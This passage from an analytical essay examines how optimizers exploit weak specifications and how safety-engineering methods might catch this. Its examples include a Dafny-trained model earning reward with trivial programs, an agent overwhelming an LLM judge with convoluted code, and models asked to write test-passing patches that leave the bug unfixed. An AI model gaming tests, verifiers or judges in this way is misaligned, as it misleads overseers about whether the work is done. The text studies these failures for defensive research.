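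*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg's patches and found that for 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which signals no error, without checking the output. GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Of the 110 patches that produced correct outputs on the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Some patches removed features people wanted or opened new security holes.

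Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only delete code, to show how little the rest of GenProg's machinery had contributed. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, whereas GenProg had found passing patches for 18. Among random changes, deletions that pass a weak test suite are much more common than correct repairs, so a search that stops at the first passing patch will usually stop at a deletion.

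Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched wrongly. This time it produced no patches. The better tests ruled out the bad patches, but GenProg did not find correct ones, probably because its search space contained few correct repairs or it could not find them efficiently. This is still a good result for safety, because when the tool returns nothing, the engineers know the bug is still there.

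Traceability would also have caught some of these patches. If a deleted feature had its own requirement, an assessor following the links would have found a requirement that no code implemented. The check would have missed any deleted feature that mattered to users but that nobody had written into the requirements.

### Compilers and undefined behaviour

The C compiler, a much older system, searches for gaps every time it compiles a program. The C standard leaves the result of many operations undefined, partly because processors handled them differently and partly because checking for them would be slow. A compiler may assume that a program never performs such an operation and use that assumption to make the program faster.

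*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) describes what this does to safety checks. Suppose a program has to write *len* bytes to memory starting at address *buf*. If *len* is enormous, buf + len can run past the highest address and wrap around to a low one, which would defeat an ordinary size check. Careful programmers therefore added a second check, which stops the program if buf + len is less than buf. But the standard leaves pointer overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. On that assumption, buf + len is never less than buf, so the compiler deletes the check because it can never be triggered.

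Wang and colleagues tried six checks of this kind on 12 well-known compilers, and every compiler deleted at least one at some setting. The 2001 version of the gcc compiler deleted one of the six, and the 2013 version deleted five because it was better at optimizing. The researchers estimated that 40% of the 8,575 C and C++ packages in the Debian operating system contained code that a compiler could discard in this way. They built a tool to find such code and used it to report 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed.

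Compiler writers were right that the programs were broken and the standard allowed the deletions, but programmers were also right that nobody would want a compiler to remove a safety check. A compiler mostly applies rules that people wrote, so it is more constrained than a process that tries millions of candidates, yet it still exposed many places where the text of the standard differed from what programmers intended.

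Avionics engineers dealt with the problem by giving up most of the optimization. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) describes the practice at Airbus. A code generator builds the flight-control program from a library of small operations, such as taking an absolute value. In the paper's case study, about 3,600 design sheets used only 145 of these operations. Because compiler optimizations are forbidden, each operation always compiles to one of a few fixed patterns of instructions. Engineers can verify those patterns thoroughly instead of checking the whole program after each compilation.

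The resulting code is slower, so Bedin França and colleagues tried CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program performs the same input and output operations as the source program, in the same order and with the same values. CompCert optimizes only moderately, but it cut the worst-case running time of the flight-control tasks by 10.6% on average. The proof applies only where the C standard defines what the source program does, so somebody must still show that the program avoids undefined behaviour.

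Closing the gap in the compiler itself now looks unlikely to slow programs much. Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, modified the LLVM compiler to let them switch off 18 ways it exploits undefined behaviour. They ran 129 performance tests on 24 programs and found that exploiting it gained very little speed overall. A few programs did slow down, one by 13%, but most of the large losses they examined were recoverable by other means.

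Airbus could forbid compiler optimization because its engineers had already written down what the software should do, and the compiler only had to translate it. A team that trains a controller can't forbid optimization, because the search produces the controller's behaviour. The team can still borrow the idea of restricting a component to a small set of outputs that people have checked, where the job allows it.

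### A model that learned to satisfy weak contracts

The verifiers in the previous section's experiments made mistakes, and models learned to exploit them. A formal verifier should prevent this because it accepts a program only with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used such a verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which programs include their own preconditions and postconditions. The model received full reward if Dafny proved the program correct and a small part of that reward if the program only compiled.

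The model's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 training steps, apparently a large improvement in writing verified software. Tan then read the model's programs for the five validation problems whose outputs the system had logged. They were short, and as training went on they settled into a few repeated templates.

One problem, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a postcondition that only required the result to be zero or more, and the model's entire program was "result := 0". In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model just called it. Tan counts both as specification hacking, but the cowbell program would give a customer the wrong answer for nearly every input, while the farm program would give the right one. The farm program's only fault is that the model learned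 nothing about calculating the area.

Dafny made no error in either case. Tan's five problems show how the model earned reward without doing the intended work, but they are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 it earned this way.

Tan responded by filtering the problems. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each one for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the task and how much of the solution it gave away. In a wider collection, 1,149 of 2,334 problems passed, but only 196 of 677 passed from the source of the original training problems. Some problems were rejected only because they were too easy. A new training run on the filtered set raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, before it fell to 0.097. This run used different problems from the first, so its lower figures don't measure how much exploitation the filter removed. A larger model that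 could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts did better, and the share of held-out problems it verified rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after.

These problems came from a public benchmark for verified programming, and many of their specifications were too weak to train on. Anyone who relies on proof needs a way to find weak specifications before an optimizer exploits them.

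### Testing the specification

Engineers can test a specification much as they test a program, by trying cases on it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of testing to train models to write the missing specification for a working Dafny program. Passing Dafny's verifier is weak evidence that a specification is good, because the postcondition "ensures true" places no constraint on the output and so verifies for any program.

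Huang and colleagues add wrong answers that a good specification should reject. They run the program on an input, record the output, and have a language model propose plausible false outputs. For a routine that finds the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] gives 5, and the false outputs include 3, 14 and 100. For an empty list, the program returns −1, and the false output is 99. A specification might cover only non-empty lists and require only that the result be at least as large as every element. It would reject 3 but accept the other false outputs, and so score 1 out of 4.

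In training, a specification earns up to 0.5 for compiling and passing the verifier, and up to another 0.5 based on the share of false outputs it rejects. Empty specifications such as "ensures true" earn zero, even if they compile. Without that penalty, an empty specification that verified would earn more than a serious attempt that failed, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 24% of the false outputs on a set of longer programs it had not trained on, up from 18%. The share of its attempts that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. Better specifications probably helped with verification, because Dafny checks each routine using only the specifications of the routines it calls. Both gains started from a low base, and the specifications still accepted most of the false outputs.

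A model can also exploit a test that uses only false outputs, because a specification that rejects every output, including the right one, passes it. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for rejecting false outputs, without first requiring its specifications to pass the verifier. The model rejected 29% of the false outputs, against 22% with the full method, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier than before training.

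A more serious limit is that Huang and colleagues take the existing program as the standard of correctness, as they acknowledge. If the program is the sorting routine that returns an empty list, its recorded output for [2, 1, 2] is the empty list, so the correct answer, [1, 2, 2], can appear among the false outputs. The specification with the best score would then require the output to always be empty. The method can detect a specification that is vague about what a program does, but not whether the program does what anyone wanted.

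For that, the examples have to come from somebody who knows the purpose. In the sorting case, three wrong outputs for the input [2, 1, 2] (the empty list, [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 2]) would be enough to expose all the faulty postconditions. A developer who thought of these examples could write them down in a minute.

### How far written specifications can go

Joshua Achiam and Steven Byrnes disagree about whether this kind of work could make advanced AI safe. In 2022 Achiam complained that almost nobody in AI alignment was saying, "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for various areas of application.

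Byrnes quotes this in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and replies that his argument about loopholes applies if developers build an AI to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions. If they build it to obey the spirit, he sees no use for a long list, because they could just write "Don't do bad things". He thinks making an AI reliably follow the spirit of 300 pages would be no easier than making it follow the spirit of that one line.

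Achiam's proposal works well for many narrow components. Byrnes himself describes how his former colleagues specified a sensor, which had to output a measurement of a given quantity every so many milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift. Such a specification can also have a gap. If testers judged noise and drift from the output alone, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would pass. The engineers can close this gap by adding a limit on the error against a reference instrument. As with the sorting routine, they know what a right answer is, so they can keep revising the specification until it allows only acceptable answers.

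Even a narrow task can be hard to specify, though. People still can't write a complete rule for detecting pedestrians, for example. Tan's filter suggests that even tasks with exact answers often come with poor specifications. Achiam compares writing specifications to pulling teeth, which seems about right, but the work is worth doing for components like these.

With an agent that runs a company, the engineers no longer know what a right answer is. Byrnes points out that when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because nobody had yet conceived of one. Developers could still list what the agent must not do, but it would choose among an enormous number of plans, many of which they had never imagined, and would favour those that made the most progress without technically breaking a rule. Byrnes is probably right if the agent is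 held only to the letter of the list, as the compilers and the cowbell program suggest.

His argument about the spirit is weaker. A system that sincerely tried to follow the spirit of its instructions would still need to know what its developers wanted, and "Don't do bad things" doesn't settle how much risk to take with a customer's money. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people's own categories depend on examples as well as rules, and a long document can supply the examples. But it can't supply the disposition to follow them, which was Byrnes's main concern.

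Commenters on the essay pointed to current practice. One said that a large part of safety work at AI companies is writing a giant specification of how a model should behave, which grows as models become more capable. Another found current language models relatively easy to align this way. A third suggested aiming for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks, which Byrnes compared to engineering a car for a warm, dry, indoor track. He accepts that developers could make language models that reliable in a particular situation, but expects the figure to collapse in unfamiliar ones, and notes that years of work had not produced a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules. The success of today's specifications is evidence about the situations where people use today's models, and the two sides disagree mostly about whether it carries over to agents with much more freedom.

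### Proof against a model of the world

To extend proof to such agents, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

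The world model allows the specification to cover the consequences of a program's output. For example, a Dafny postcondition can limit the dose that a drug-dosing program outputs, but proving anything about what that dose will do requires a model of the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the risk of specification gaming. They warn that a proxy for harm can fail once a system optimizes against it, so the specification may have to be highly accurate. They also require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the system has done so, it can't score any higher on that specification by optimizing further, as it could with an unbounded reward.

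This removes one source of pressure but leaves the gap. The cowbell postcondition was fully satisfiable, and the model satisfied it with a zero. An agent also has a task, and it will choose the plan that does best on that task among those that meet the safety specification. If a harmful plan that the specification fails to exclude does best, the agent will choose it.

The paper's examples vary widely in how much they specify. For translating a program from C into another language, the specification is that the two programs behave equivalently and that the new one is free of listed kinds of security flaw. This is reasonably clear, though difficult to prove. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which states the aim but does not define harm. The researchers acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general, and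 suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ.

They also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when one part is hard to specify. Nobody can define a pedestrian completely, but engineers can require that a car not collide with things, whether or not its software recognises them as people. Similarly, proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens does not require a general definition of harm. These are the proposal's most convincing uses, because people can write the requirements down and check them.

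The proof also depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will in fact be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the probability of completing a thousand steps without an error is only 37%. Raising that probability to 99% requires an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand per step.

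Search makes the error rate ε harder to establish. The rate has to hold for the plans the agent chooses, and an agent that compares millions of plans may favour those that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary plans would then greatly underestimate ε, just as a random sample of behaviours underestimates the chance of an exploit.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the model cautious. It should include every relevant effect that might occur and, for something as unpredictable as a person, a set of possible behaviours, so the proof must hold for all of them. They also want monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup when one fails. Caution protects against errors that a search would otherwise exploit, but it limits what the system can do. If a toddler in the model can run in any direction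 at any moment, a household robot may have few movements near the child that can be proved safe.

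## Hazard analysis and design review

Most safety requirements begin as entries on a list of hazards. If nobody in a hazard workshop thinks of a hazard, nobody writes a requirement for it, designs a safeguard or plans a test. Because people forget things, safety engineers use methods that have them ask the same questions about every part of a system. These methods will work on an optimizer only if the questions lead people to think of the behaviours its search would find.

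### Four ways to prompt a team

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes each component in turn, lists the ways it can fail and traces the consequences up through the system. For the reactor's pressure trip, the team would ask what happens if the sensor sticks, reads low or has a broken cable. In fault tree analysis, the team instead starts from one bad event, such as a burst vessel, and works back through its causes, joining them with AND and OR. The vessel bursts if the pressure rises too high and the trip fails, and the trip fails if the sensor, the controller or the valve fails. When the causes are independent, the team can multiply their probabilities at each AND.

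The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains that HAZOP users look for deviations from intended operation instead of failed components. They pick a parameter, such as flow into the reactor, and combine it with standard guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "Reverse flow" might remind someone that a tank downstream sometimes has the higher pressure. The guide words are meant to stimulate ideas, and the success of a study depends greatly on the analysts and how well they work together.

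System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, treats accidents as failures of control. These can happen while every component works as designed. Mylius (2025) describes its four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

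- the controller does not give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it and this causes a hazard
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the controller applies it for too long or stops too soon

Finally, they work out why each unsafe command might occur, which gives them the loss scenarios.

### The surveillance camera in the workshop

Suppose a team analyses the surveillance camera before anyone trains it. Its reward will count detections of people, and training will teach it to stay on one person and leave seven of its eight sectors unwatched. The HAZOP group looks at the sweep and the number of detections, while the STPA group looks at the controller's command to move to the next sector. They would probably write something like this.

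| Prompt | Likely entry | Does it expose the gamed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP: no sweep | The motor jams and most sectors go unwatched | The effect, with the wrong cause |
| HAZOP: less sweep | Worn gears slow each pass | The effect in part, with the wrong cause |
| HAZOP: reverse sweep | The camera turns the other way, with no harm | No |
| HAZOP: fewer detections | A dirty lens hides people | No |
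| HAZOP: more detections | Posters and shadows set off false alarms | No |
| STPA: command not given | The camera stays on one sector while someone enters another | Yes |
| STPA: command given | The camera turns away from an intruder it has just found | No |
| STPA: command too early or too late | The camera waits too long on a busy sector | Yes |
| STPA: command applied too long or too briefly | The turn stops short and leaves a blind strip | No |

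"More detections" describes what the gamed controller achieves, but the detections are all genuine, so a team is likely to see the higher count as good performance and move on to false alarms. The prompt about giving the command may even do harm, because a team worried about losing sight of an intruder could require the camera to keep a detected person in view, and a camera that follows people all night would meet that requirement.

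The deviation "no sweep" identifies the right effect, but the team also needs the cause to choose the right safeguard. If the team blames the motor, it will add a sensor that checks the motor, and that sensor will detect no fault while the camera stays fixed on one person. FMEA has the same weakness. Every component works, so the team will find no fault unless it lists the reward function as a component that can fail.

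STPA does better here because the analysts have to ask why a working controller would withhold the command. If their diagram includes the training process and the reward, they can work out which behaviour earns the most reward with a minute of arithmetic. If it shows only the finished camera, with a box marked "controller", they may record the cause as "software error".

A planning camera that finds a television across the road is harder to anticipate. The HAZOP group has already listed false detections from posters and shadows, and could easily add a television. It has also listed a camera that stops sweeping. But a HAZOP team usually considers one deviation at a time, and here the false detections cause the camera to stop. A fault tree can join the two with an AND, but a team that treats them as independent will badly underestimate how often they occur together. A regular sweep of eight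 sectors would point the camera at the television for an eighth of the night, but the planner would keep it there all night.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that nobody has shown that the existing guide words work for machine learning, and says they might miss some deviations. A question such as "What is the highest-scoring way to do this job badly?" would lead a team towards both camera behaviours. But the team would still be guessing at what a search might find, and could consider far fewer candidates than the search can.

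### Whether a gamed reward is an ordinary fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and engineers already use FMEA to trace faults to failures and hazards. Salay and colleagues trace the same chain in their example of a car that exploits its sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close. In their analysis, a fault in the reward function causes the failure, which creates the hazard. They apply the same reasoning to a car that breaks traffic laws to arrive sooner.

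Salay and colleagues also argue that machine learning has its own kinds of fault, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm, but no new kinds of failure. A fault can only raise the component's error rate, so that the component gives a wrong output for some input. They conclude that the existing failure analysis applies, because most software failures have that form, but they recommend fault-finding tools designed for machine learning.

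This classification seems right and is useful in practice. Under it, a manufacturer can't leave a gamed reward out of the safety analysis on the grounds that the car did something clever. Because a person wrote the reward, someone can be responsible for correcting it.

But engineers can classify a fault after something has gone wrong, as with the water alarm, without having had a method for finding it beforehand. The argument about error rates has another weakness. An error rate summarises the danger well if the inputs don't depend on what the component does. But a car that chooses its lane, speed and distance also chooses many of its inputs, so it can bring about the situations in which its errors occur.

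This affects the ratings that decide how much work a hazard gets. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate a hazardous event's severity, how well people could control it, and exposure, meaning how often a vehicle is in the situation where the event could do harm. On the scale from A to D, an event that could kill and that drivers mostly cannot control gets level B if cars spend less than 1% of their driving time in that situation, C if they spend 1% to 10%, and D if they spend more than 10%.

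Suppose a car's sensor overestimates the distance to one type of trailer, and human drivers spend half a percent of their time behind such trailers. The analysts rate the hazard level B. Training then penalises the car for every moment it registers another vehicle as too close. The car is penalised less behind these trailers, so it learns to follow them and ends up doing so 12% of the time. The hazard now belongs at level D, although the analysts' arithmetic was correct. A level D rating would have brought a strong recommendation for redundancy, and a second, different sensor might have revealed the exploit.

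The analysts took their exposure figure from human driving, where nothing searches for rare situations. Search makes such figures unreliable for the same reason it makes a one-in-a-million exploit likely. A cautious team could assume the highest exposure for any situation the software can steer into. The standard would still work, but many more hazards would need the most demanding treatment.

### Stating hazards as outcomes

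A better defense of hazard analysis is that analysts don't need to list every route to a hazard. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions. Mylius shows how analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, so "the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities" becomes "the agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities".

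For the camera, the hazard could be that a sector goes unwatched for more than ten seconds. The constraint forbids this whether the motor jams, the camera stays on a person or a television, or the cause is one that nobody has imagined. The list of hazards can be short. In the guideline that accompanies *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) suggest starting with two to six system-level hazards. Because the analysts assume worst-case conditions, they don't have to estimate how often an intruder would arrive while a sector is unwatched.

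A small drone study shows the benefit. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to controllers that learn by trial and error and trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest. One constraint was that the drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In 20 flights past a single tree without wind, the drone succeeded every time but also broke this limit, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

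Someone still has to measure the outcome. Senczyszyn and colleagues scored obstacle avoidance with

penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh,

where d_thresh is the minimum distance and d_lidar is the distance according to the drone's own laser sensor. At a true distance of 0.10 metres, an accurate sensor gives a penalty of −3. If the sensor reads 0.20 metres, the penalty is only −1. They used this formula to evaluate the drone, and afterwards added a penalty for breaking the minimum distance to its training reward. If the new penalty relies on the same sensor, training will favour approaches from angles where the sensor reads too far, which is the trick that Salay and colleagues described for cars.

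The wording of a constraint can also leave loopholes. Suppose "watched" means that the camera points at a sector. A camera could then stay on one person for 9.3 seconds out of every ten and sweep across the other seven sectors in a tenth of a second each. This would satisfy the constraint, but the images of those seven sectors would be too blurred to show anyone. If the team anticipates this, it can require the camera to stay on each sector long enough to recognise a person.

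The team also can't tell from the stated outcome how dependable a safeguard has to be. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of a risk. Suppose the team adds an alarm for when a sector has gone unwatched for ten seconds, and the alarm fails to sound once in every 200 times it is needed. If it is needed only when a motor jams, about once a year, it will fail about once in 200 years. If the controller lingers on people 20 times a night, the same alarm will fail about every ten days. The constraint is the same in both cases, so the team also needs to know how often the controller will break it.

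The reply largely succeeds for deciding what to forbid, because a team that states forbidden outcomes also rules out behaviours it could never have listed. The team still needs to know the routes to those outcomes to judge how often a safeguard will have to act and whether the controller can fool the sensor that the safeguard depends on.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning agent that sets insulin doses, and tools that generate images from text. They found that its steps worked for all three with some adaptation. They also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change a system's capabilities faster than people revise its safeguards, a cause of hazards that analysts of conventional equipment rarely consider.

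Of the three, the insulin agent is the most like the camera. It was still at the research stage, and was meant to choose the dose and timing of insulin for an artificial pancreas from a glucose monitor's readings. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios for the pancreas in operation. The scenarios included an improperly designed reward function and incorrect observations from a faulty monitor.

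A developer can learn from the first of these where to look, but not what the agent might do. A separate analysis of how people would design the agent was more specific, and included a reward that favours short-term drops in glucose at the expense of the patient's long-term health. The analysts found this specification gap by talking through the design, before any patient had used the system.

They did not combine the reward and the monitor into one scenario. Suppose the monitor reads too high when glucose is low, and the agent earns reward for keeping the readings in the healthy range. The agent could collect its full reward while keeping the patient's glucose slightly too low. An FMEA team would regard the monitor's error as a nuisance that affects some doses, but training on the readings rewards the agent for exploiting it. STPA allows a scenario to have several causes, as Rismani and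 colleagues point out, so an analyst could have written this one down, but the method doesn't prompt for it.

The team did not compare its lists with a record of later failures, so nobody knows how many other scenarios it missed. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' views and assumptions, and suggest having several different analysts compare their lists. None of their cases involved an AI agent with broad freedom to act. Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise say that they cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. When they tested their drone in increasing wind, its success rate fell from 100% in still air to 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. These results are useful for setting limits on where to fly, but they don't show what further training against the reward would find, because increasing the wind does not involve searching for the drone's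 weak points.

There is better evidence that STPA finds mistakes in conventional software. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and if the company had done the analysis at the outset, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

AI companies don't describe anything this systematic in their published safety frameworks. Mylius looked at the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as they stood in 2025, and found mentions of expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no structured method for identifying hazards. Companies may do more than they publish, but an outsider reading the frameworks can't tell which questions the experts asked, and so can't judge what they probably missed.

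### Why a reward function can pass review

Hazard analysts work from a description of the system, while design reviewers read the design itself. In an ordinary code review, reviewers compare the code with its requirement, look for inputs the programmer forgot and check that it follows the coding rules. But Salay and colleagues examined the software techniques in ISO 26262 and found that a walk-through can't be used directly on a neural network, because people can't follow its workings. The reward function, however, is often a few lines of readable code.

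A reviewer could easily approve the camera's reward, because it adds one point for each person detected, as required, and the code has no bugs. The problem is how a camera can earn those points, which depends on the surroundings and the search as well as the code.

Specific questions can help reviewers find more flaws. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 papers on self-driving. In one check, the reviewer takes two examples of behaviour and asks whether the reward favours the one that people agree is better. A reviewer who compared a steady sweep with a long stare would find that the camera's reward fails this check. Another check is to look for desired outcomes that the reward leaves out, which for the camera would include coverage of the area.

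A third check is how much risk the reward encourages. Suppose a car earns 1 point for a completed trip, loses 10 for a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. If p is the chance of a crash, driving has an expected score of (1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 1 in 11. The car would therefore set out even if it expected to crash on one trip in twelve, although a reviewer might think that a crash penalty ten times the reward sounds strict.

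Knox and colleagues found that most, and often all, of the published rewards failed the tests in their first three checks. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues advise rewarding the measured outcome without specifying how to achieve it, which is close to STPA's advice on hazards.

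The check for "learnable loopholes" addresses gaming most directly, but it requires a trained system and can't be done from the text of the reward alone. If trained systems show a pattern of bad behaviour, the reviewer asks whether the reward encourages it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages undesired behaviour, and found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards in this field. The car that exploits its sensors would also pass the other checks, because the reward favours keeping a distance from other cars, as people do.

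More recent experiments confirm that little can be learned from a reward function's text about the behavior it will produce. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. All eight passed an automatic verification step before training, but the trained robots' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

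The researchers also examined the rewards that came with existing robot benchmarks. Of 67 trained controllers for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To show that the rewards were at fault and not just the training, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The robot did lose points on a separate score based on human preferences. Only two people did the rating, both of them authors, but pressing that hard on a patient is clearly wrong even without a larger panel.

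Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, want firms to review a reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy. In their fraud detection example, a bank sets one penalty for missing a fraud and another for refusing an honest customer. If it tunes a model to reduce missed fraud and nobody reviews the limit on wrongful refusals, the model may refuse some groups far more often, even though it has no direct information about group membership. Reviewers of a risk policy would ask who bears the consequences of each error and who approved the balance between them. This would probably catch missing outcomes and badly chosen weights, which are common faults according to Knox and colleagues. It is less likely to catch an exploit that depends on a sensor, a simulator or a piece of checking software, because a sound policy can still rely on a faulty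 measurement.

### Attacking the checker before training

When the reward comes from a program that checks answers (a verifier), developers can search the program for flaws before a model exploits them. They can use fuzzing, a software engineering technique that involves automatically generating many awkward inputs and checking whether the program mishandles any. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic, structured commands to other software, and short programs.

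Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each verifier. The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted an answer if the first number in it was right. The faulty command verifier checked that the required fields were present but ignored their values. The faulty program verifier ran only tests that the programmer could see, and also accepted a program that just printed the expected text. Ray's fuzzer then altered answers to exploit these flaws, for example by giving the right number and then contradicting it. The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers, while the faulty ones accepted 83% of those for arithmetic, 87% for commands and 56% for programs.

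Ray added the strict checks one at a time and could see which ones mattered. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong arithmetic answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory answers then removed none of the 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed all of them. For programs, refusing to count printed text reduced the number of wrong programs accepted from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests removed the rest.

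The faults were also easy to find by trial and error. Ray's program searched a fixed set of answer templates, with only the reward as feedback, and found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 trials with commands. When a simple search optimized against the faulty arithmetic verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were correct.

These percentages describe inputs that Ray designed to cause trouble, so they don't estimate how often real verifiers fail. Ray planted the bugs, chose the alterations and wrote the strict verifiers. Their perfect score means only that the fuzzer produced nothing they got wrong. Ray also did not train a neural network. A test on existing software gave a milder result. The widely available arithmetic checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text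 but not as a marked final answer.

A fuzzer resembles a list of guide words because it works from a list of expected mistakes. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an exploit that such a list could easily omit. An agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the task and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers blocked this with an extra check on style. They also tested their verifier by altering correct sequences of actions, keeping some correct and making others wrong. This is a sensible way to check ordinary judgements, but slightly altered correct answers do not resemble the pointless code that overwhelmed the model.

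Developers can find exploits missing from their own list by having a capable model search for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then compared each successful patch with the correct fix to confirm that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 22% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%. The tests were the same in both cases, so the measured share of exploitable tasks depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

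Rajan's repeated runs also give a rare measure of how much one search can miss. Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 exploitable tasks in three runs, and 35 different tasks in total. A developer who stopped after one run would have missed six or seven of them, and a fourth run might have found more. Teams could test hazard workshops in a similar way, by having several groups analyse the same system and counting the hazards that only one group found.

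Exploitable tasks are common in well-known benchmarks too. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five collections and found exploits in 22% of them. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare models, 47 of the 89 tasks were exploitable. Repeated rounds of attack and repair made cheating much harder but did not eliminate it.

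A developer can also predict some wrong rewards without an attacker. Before the training experiment on leaky tests, Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and marked those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The tasks with the most such answers were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. This worked because training in that experiment mostly rewarded mistakes the model was already making. The audit showed which tasks would produce wrong rewards but not how much harm those rewards would do, which was very little in Zhang's small models.

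Sampling the untrained model will mostly miss exploits that the model almost never produces, so the two kinds of audit complement each other. Neither is expensive compared with training a large model. Rajan's attacks and checks on the 49 tasks cost $14.36 in model fees and took a few hours of computing.

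## Test evidence and statistical confidence

Audits like Rajan's show that a gap exists, but safety engineers also have to estimate how often the finished product will fail. For a reactor trip system, design reviews help them do this. Engineers cannot review a trained network in the same way, and Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings cannot be analysed. Confidence in such software has to come mostly from testing.

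### The failure-free test rule

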